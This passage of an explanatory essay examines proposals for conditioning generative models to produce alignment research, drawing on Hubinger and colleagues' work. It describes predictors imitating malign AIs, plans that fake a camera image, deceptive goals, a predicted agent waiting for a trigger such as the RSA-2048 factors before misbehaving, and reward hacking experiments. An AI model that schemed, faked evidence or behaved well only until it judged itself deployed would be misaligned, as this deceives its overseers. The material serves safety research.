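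The floor is lower if the malign system would rarely fake the requested text. If it would do so in only one of 1,000 cases, its share falls by a factor of 1,000. We don't know either number for a real model, so the argument identifies a danger but doesn't show where it begins.

A similar problem arises when a model chooses actions by predicting what a camera in a vault will show. Conditioning on the camera showing a diamond produces actions that protect the diamond, but also actions that put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. If protecting the diamond is hard and faking the image is easy, most of the plans that meet the condition will fake it. Better prediction doesn't help, because both kinds of plan lead to the same image.

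Hubinger and colleagues agree that using such a model to choose actions directly would require access to what it knows beyond the images. They would rather use predictors to generate the work of human researchers, but this still requires convincing evidence that the author is human.

### Asking for human work

Hubinger and colleagues examine several ways to keep a predictor from imitating a malign AI:

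| Proposal | Why it might help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | A valid proof might be harmless whoever wrote it | Few useful outputs have such a check, and reading one could still be dangerous |
| Describe a world where a disaster has stopped chip production | Fewer AIs could exist there | An AI that existed before the disaster could have faked the evidence for it |
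| Ask about the past | Powerful AI was less likely then | Recent training data may contradict the request |
| Describe a world where developers build AI safely | An AI author would more likely be benign | Someone needs to know a safe method already |
| Ask the model how to condition it | People are more likely to solve this than all of alignment | A malign AI could be the predicted author of this advice too |
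| Split research into many short projects | Each project is plausible human work | Each extra sample is another chance to imitate a malign AI |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn to predict only human text | Some AI text may slip through, and AIs could influence human writers |
| Ask only for what people could do | A human remains the likeliest author | Work beyond human ability stays out of reach |

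Splitting up research works only if the projects run in parallel. If the user feeds each result into the next request, the combined history becomes less and less likely. Five results that each had a one-in-a-hundred chance would together have a one-in-ten-billion chance, which could easily fall below the floor.

The proposals also depend on how likely malign AIs are in the predicted future. Asking for text from that future is unsafe if they are likely, and safer if they are unlikely, but then people also need less help. To reduce the overall risk, the conditions have to make a human author substantially more likely than it would otherwise be.

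Asking for less is the most dependable of these ideas, because it avoids unlikely requests. Users could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning could produce work as good as what a group of highly capable people might do in about five years under perfect conditions. They hope this would be enough to help align the next generation of systems, for which they expect conditioning to be unsafe.

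### Does it matter whose goal it is?

A model can write a schemer's plan without having the schemer's goals, which some advocates regard as the main advantage of conditioning. Next-token training rewards accurate probabilities, so it gives an ideal predictor no incentive to hide its calculations or push the world towards any outcome. Researchers could in principle read the schemer's motives from the network's internal activity. Engineers could also run the predictor inside ordinary software that checks its outputs and shuts it down on command.

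Training a network to maximize a reward might give the network itself a goal, which it could have a reason to conceal. Conditioning on a high reward changes only the input, so the same network can still predict poor or harmless behavior given a different input.

Distinguishing the model's goals from the character's offers little protection once someone carries out the plan, because a predicted schemer's instructions do as much damage as a real schemer's. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* also warns that a predicted agent might behave well until it saw evidence that its outputs affected the real world. One example would be the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are extremely hard to find but easy to check. The best argument for the distinction is therefore that it makes dangerous plans easier to detect.

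Hubinger and colleagues add that prediction may be an unusually easy goal to train into a model. They expect deception to be more likely when the intended goal is complicated, because it might then be easier for the model to learn a simple goal of its own, plus the ability to work out what its trainers want, than to learn the intended goal. Predicting the next token is a simpler goal than satisfying human preferences if the model already understands the world, since most of the difficulty of prediction lies in that understanding.

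But a model has to represent which data it is predicting as well as how to predict, which makes its goal more complicated. Reinforcement learning could also still turn a predictor into an agent with its own goal. A predictor might search for useful algorithms while making a prediction and run a harmful one. Unlike an agent with good values, a pure predictor would have no reason to try to avoid this.

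Predictions can also change the world. If traders follow a model's forecasts, a predicted fall in a share price can cause them to sell and make the forecast come true. A model that takes this effect into account might favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Training on text that already exists neither rewards nor penalizes this.

According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, preliminary tests suggest that GPT-3 simply draws on how people usually react to its text. As a proposed safeguard, people would commit to ignoring a forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model what happens in that case. This could still fail if other predictors influence the same world.

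### Could incoherence be a safety feature?

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses each action as if the people in its training data would take all the later ones. This might limit the model's agency, because it would rate a harmful plan with many careful steps as unlikely to succeed if ordinary people would probably fail to finish it.

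In the ten-round version of the card game, this protection is the 1/*p* bound applied one move at a time. Random players win about a quarter of games, so conditioning on a win can make the winning run of ten diamonds at most about four times as common. If diamonds were the only way to win, the conditioned player would start with a diamond every time, so incoherence gives little protection when only the harmful plan can succeed.

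Incoherence discourages long beneficial plans as much as harmful ones. To keep this safeguard, a company would also have to give up some of the improvement from retraining a model on its own actions.

### Evidence from experiments

Few published experiments directly compare conditioning with reinforcement learning on reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a score. Carey's 2019 tests come closest. In them, imitating high-scoring people did better than maximizing a misleading objective. This is good evidence for staying close to human behavior, but not for preferring conditioning to plain imitation, which did slightly better on two of the three tasks.

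Two later experiments, designed for other purposes, are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues got ever-shorter answers from critiques that praised brevity, which suggests that repeated conditioning can amplify a flaw in the feedback, much as a reward maximizer would. In Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's task, reinforcement learning made invalid steps rarer, while retraining on successful answers, the method closest to conditioning, preserved them.
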